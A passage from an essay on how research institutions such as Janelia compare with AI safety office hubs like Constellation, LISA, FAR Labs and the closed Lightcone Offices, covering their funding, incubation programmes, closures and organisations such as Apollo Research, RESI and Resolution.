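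Long projects at Flatiron are often software. HumanBase, Troyanskaya's repository of genomics data, will stay useful only if someone keeps adding new datasets and repairing the code. A Flatiron fellow leaves after two or three years, but the Simons Foundation can keep staff on a program for much longer. The founders built the institute partly for this reason.

HHMI's other programme offers some evidence that longer commitments improve research. In *Incentives and Creativity* (2011), the economists Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso compared HHMI investigators with similarly accomplished scientists who relied on grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). HHMI tolerated early failure and judged people over longer periods, while NIH grants had shorter cycles and more closely defined goals. After their appointment, HHMI investigators produced many more highly cited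 papers, but also more papers that did badly, and they were more likely to move into new topics.

The economists adjusted for the scientists' earlier records, but HHMI's selectors may have noticed potential that those records didn't capture. HHMI also funded its investigators generously, so patience may not be the only cause. The study covered scientists at universities and similar institutions, not at Janelia. An investigator who loses HHMI's support may still have a university post, whereas a Janelia group leader loses the laboratory too. A promise of patience may also encourage risky work less at Janelia now that its scientists have seen HHMI change its plans.

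### How an organisation starts at a hub

An organisation at a hub starts when its founders find money and people, and the host can only make that easier. Constellation at first ran an incubator for founders at the earliest stage, including people who hadn't yet settled on an idea. Founders came for four months, which Constellation could extend, and had to be in the office at least two days a week. Their employees couldn't take part.

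Constellation's newer programme, the Founders Residency, takes people who have tested their idea and need to turn it into an organisation. The next group will have three to six teams of up to four people and will work in Berkeley from 11 January to 2 July 2027. After a week of introductions, each team meets regularly with a member of Constellation's staff who helps with decisions and contacts. In about the fourth month, they review what has changed and what the organisation needs. Constellation expects most teams to move to their own premises at the end, though some may remain affiliates.

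Constellation charges residents nothing and takes no share in their companies. It doesn't fund them either, although it still lists the incubator elsewhere as offering four months of funding. It expects most teams to arrive with money, and can introduce the others to funders that make grants of $250,000 or more. If pay and benefits cost $180,000 a year per person, a team of four would spend a $250,000 grant in about four months. That is shorter than the residency, so founders would have to spend part of their stay looking for the next grant.

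LISA's early plan was to lower small groups' overheads by subsidising offices and operations and helping with legal work, according to its funding proposal. Catalyze, a separate incubation programme, introduced eleven new organisations after its London round in the winter of 2024–25 and thanked LISA's office staff for their help. Some of the organisations had received initial funding, but that is an early measure of success, and founders selected by an incubator might have started something anyway. One member organisation told LISA that handing over chores such as ordering food and equipment saved it time, and that it wanted to stay even if the office moved.

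### Apollo Research from start to independence

Apollo Research started with eight researchers and engineers a few months before LISA opened. It had some starter funding but expected to be $1.4 million short in its first year. Another nonprofit, Rethink Priorities, was its fiscal sponsor. LISA provided desks once it opened, but not Apollo's legal status or research funding.

In January 2026 Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was leaving its sponsor to become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company committed to a public purpose. It wanted to meet growing demand for its tests of advanced AI models and to sell tools for monitoring AI agents that write code. The investment firm 50Y led its first funding round. The new company bought the nonprofit's intellectual property at a price set by an outside valuer, so that the charity was compensated for what its donors had funded.

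Apollo Research reserved a board seat for a director who is independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission first. It chose Daniel Kokotajlo, one of Constellation's users. In a job advertisement, *People Ops, Associate/Senior Associate (Expression of Interest)*, Apollo reported having about 35 people in London and the rest of Europe. By May 2026 it also had an office in San Francisco.

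Apollo doesn't appear to have announced when, or whether, it gave up its desks at LISA. It didn't need LISA's permission to grow, and LISA had no claim on the company. A Janelia project team that wanted to become a company would need HHMI's cooperation, because HHMI employs the team and owns the equipment. But Apollo also had to find a sponsor, donors and then investors, which Janelia's scientists don't have to do.

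### How quickly a hub can change

Constellation opened applications for the Founders Residency on 19 October and will have teams at their desks twelve weeks later. In summer 2026 it also added the Generator Residency, a three-month programme for people who want to build projects that help the whole AI safety field. By contrast, HHMI planned to choose Janelia's second research area in 2019 or 2020, and work in that area began in 2022.

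The mix of research at LISA changes without a decision by LISA. According to LISA, the training programmes in its office have included LASR, MATS, ARENA, PIBBSS and Pivotal. Each brings in a new group of researchers for weeks or months and chooses its own topics. If it became urgent to study how AI agents attack computer networks, these programmes could recruit mentors in that area for their next rounds while existing members carried on with other work. Janelia had to close laboratories to make a comparable change.

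A hub can't keep a team together for a decade, however, because it doesn't employ the team or pay for most of its research. Suppose a group at LISA needs ten years to build a standard set of tests for AI models and is funded by two-year grants. It would have to renew its funding four times, so its chance of reaching year ten would be about 41% if each renewal had an 80% chance of success, and about 66% if each had a 90% chance. A larger team with several funders would have better odds, as would one with income from customers, which may be one advantage of Apollo's change.

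### The Lightcone Offices

Lightcone, the organisation that runs the online forum LessWrong, opened an office in Berkeley in August 2021 for people working on catastrophic risks, effective altruism and rationality. It closed the office in March 2023. Oliver Habryka and Ben Pace, who helped run the office, published the messages they had sent to its users in *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* (2023). They wrote that 500 to 600 people used the office in total, including guests and people who came for parties.

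Rent for the Lightcone Offices was $70,000 a month, food and drink about $35,000, and contractors about $5,000. Habryka and Pace also estimated the cost of Lightcone's staff time at about $75,000 a year. The total was about $1.4 million a year, roughly two and a half times the annual grant that FAR Labs later received. A commenter on *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* calculated $2.22 million by counting the yearly staff cost as a monthly one.

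Habryka closed the office mainly because he had lost trust in the community it served. He had assumed that the community was roughly on course to solve the world's most important problems, so helping it grow was valuable. He already doubted this when FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder gave heavily to effective altruist causes, collapsed in November 2022, and the collapse made his doubts much stronger. He also suspected that some alignment research had made AI products easier to sell and so sped up the race to build them. If so, an office that helped nearly everyone in the field might do harm.

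He had given in to social pressure to exclude interesting but slightly awkward people from the office, and later thought this was probably a terrible mistake. He also worried that the office had strengthened a social hierarchy in which people feared being left out of an inner circle.

Pace objected more to offices as a way of helping people. An operator promises a basic service and then has to leave people alone, which makes it hard to experiment. A second site would also have taken much of the staff's attention. He thought people in the office invested little in one another and started few new projects together unless they already had a long history. New neighbours in the Paris study took at least two years to start publishing together, so the office may have closed before some of its effects could appear. One user who commented on the closure said working there had more than tripled how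 fast they learned alignment research.

Users got eight weeks' notice that the office would close. Pace interviewed 13 individual users and the leaders of the three organisations based there (FAR.AI, AI Impacts and Encultured) about how the closure would affect them. He also offered to put people in touch with WeWork, the landlord, so they could rent rooms themselves for $1,000 to $6,000 a month.

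FAR.AI opened FAR Labs that same month, and AI Impacts was working there by the end of the year. Another commenter understood that the organisations had raised money for a new office within a few weeks, from the same pool of funders as Lightcone. Lightcone's leaders could stop running an office, but they couldn't stop its occupants from working or funders from paying for a replacement. Habryka's worry about indiscriminate growth therefore had little effect on the work of two of the office's three main occupants.

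Lightcone later opened Lighthaven, a venue in Berkeley that groups can hire for events, as it announced in *The Lighthaven Campus is open for bookings*. Lightcone can turn down an event there without evicting anyone. Pace had already written that he would prefer a continuous programme of events and workshops, perhaps with a small office for independent researchers, to long-term support for a fixed group of people.

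### What survives a closure

| | Lightcone Offices, 2023 | Janelia's rodent laboratories, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Eight weeks | About three years |
| Help for those leaving | Advice and an introduction to the landlord | $1 million for each laboratory leader |
| Researchers' jobs | Outside employers kept paying them | HHMI will stop employing them at Janelia |
| Where the work can continue | Any office | An institution with a post, a laboratory and animal facilities |
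| What happened next | FAR.AI opened a hub the same month | Laboratory leaders are looking for posts |

HHMI gave much longer notice, but its scientists have much more to replace. A programmer leaving the Lightcone Offices needed a desk and an internet connection, while a rodent laboratory needs animal housing, special equipment and an employer willing to pay for both. Three years' notice is probably enough for a well-known senior scientist, but may not be for someone who arrived in 2024 and has published little.

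If HHMI withdrew from Janelia altogether, about 600 people would lose their employer at once. In 2019 the campus housed more than a quarter of its workers, so many would also have to move. HHMI could sell the buildings, but a buyer might have no use for a neuroscience campus, and the project teams would probably break up.

If Janelia closed, other scientists could go on using its dyes, microscopes and fly maps, but would lose the specialists who improve them. By 2019, it had sent more than 5,600 dye samples to over 900 laboratories, and companies were selling some of its microscopes. When a hub closes, its member organisations keep their results and the staff who produced them, unless they have also lost the hub's donor.

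### Organisations that combine the two

FAR.AI has its own researchers as well as tenants at FAR Labs. If a tenant leaves, FAR.AI's researchers can continue their work, and if FAR.AI drops a project, AI Impacts, a tenant, isn't affected. FAR Labs has a separate grant, which gives tenants some protection if FAR.AI's research loses its funding.

The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI) in Cambridge, Massachusetts, is also organised around its own research. It wants to design AI systems whose safety properties researchers can analyse before release, much as cryptographers analyse codes. According to RESI, its founders are the cryptographers Shafi Goldwasser and Vinod Vaikuntanathan, and Adam Tauman Kalai, who left OpenAI's safety staff to start it. Working groups will choose their own structure, and visitors will keep the institute in touch with AI companies. Like Janelia, RESI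 wants to bring together people from several disciplines to work on a few hard problems and to protect junior researchers' credit for joint work.

Resolution, a new alignment laboratory, is closer to Janelia in its funding. *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* reports a base grant of $108 million and a further $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs. Coefficient Giving is Resolution's only funder for now. The base grant is nearly four times the combined total of the published grants to the three hubs. Resolution hopes to use AI systems to do part of the alignment research, so it needs much more computing than most hub occupants do.

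Coefficient Giving funds Resolution but, unlike HHMI at Janelia, doesn't employ the researchers. It can withhold the conditional funding if hiring goes badly. Resolution can look for other donors and plans to do so once it has results. The base grant includes a small budget for outside alignment research and for shared services in the field, so some of the money may reach hubs.
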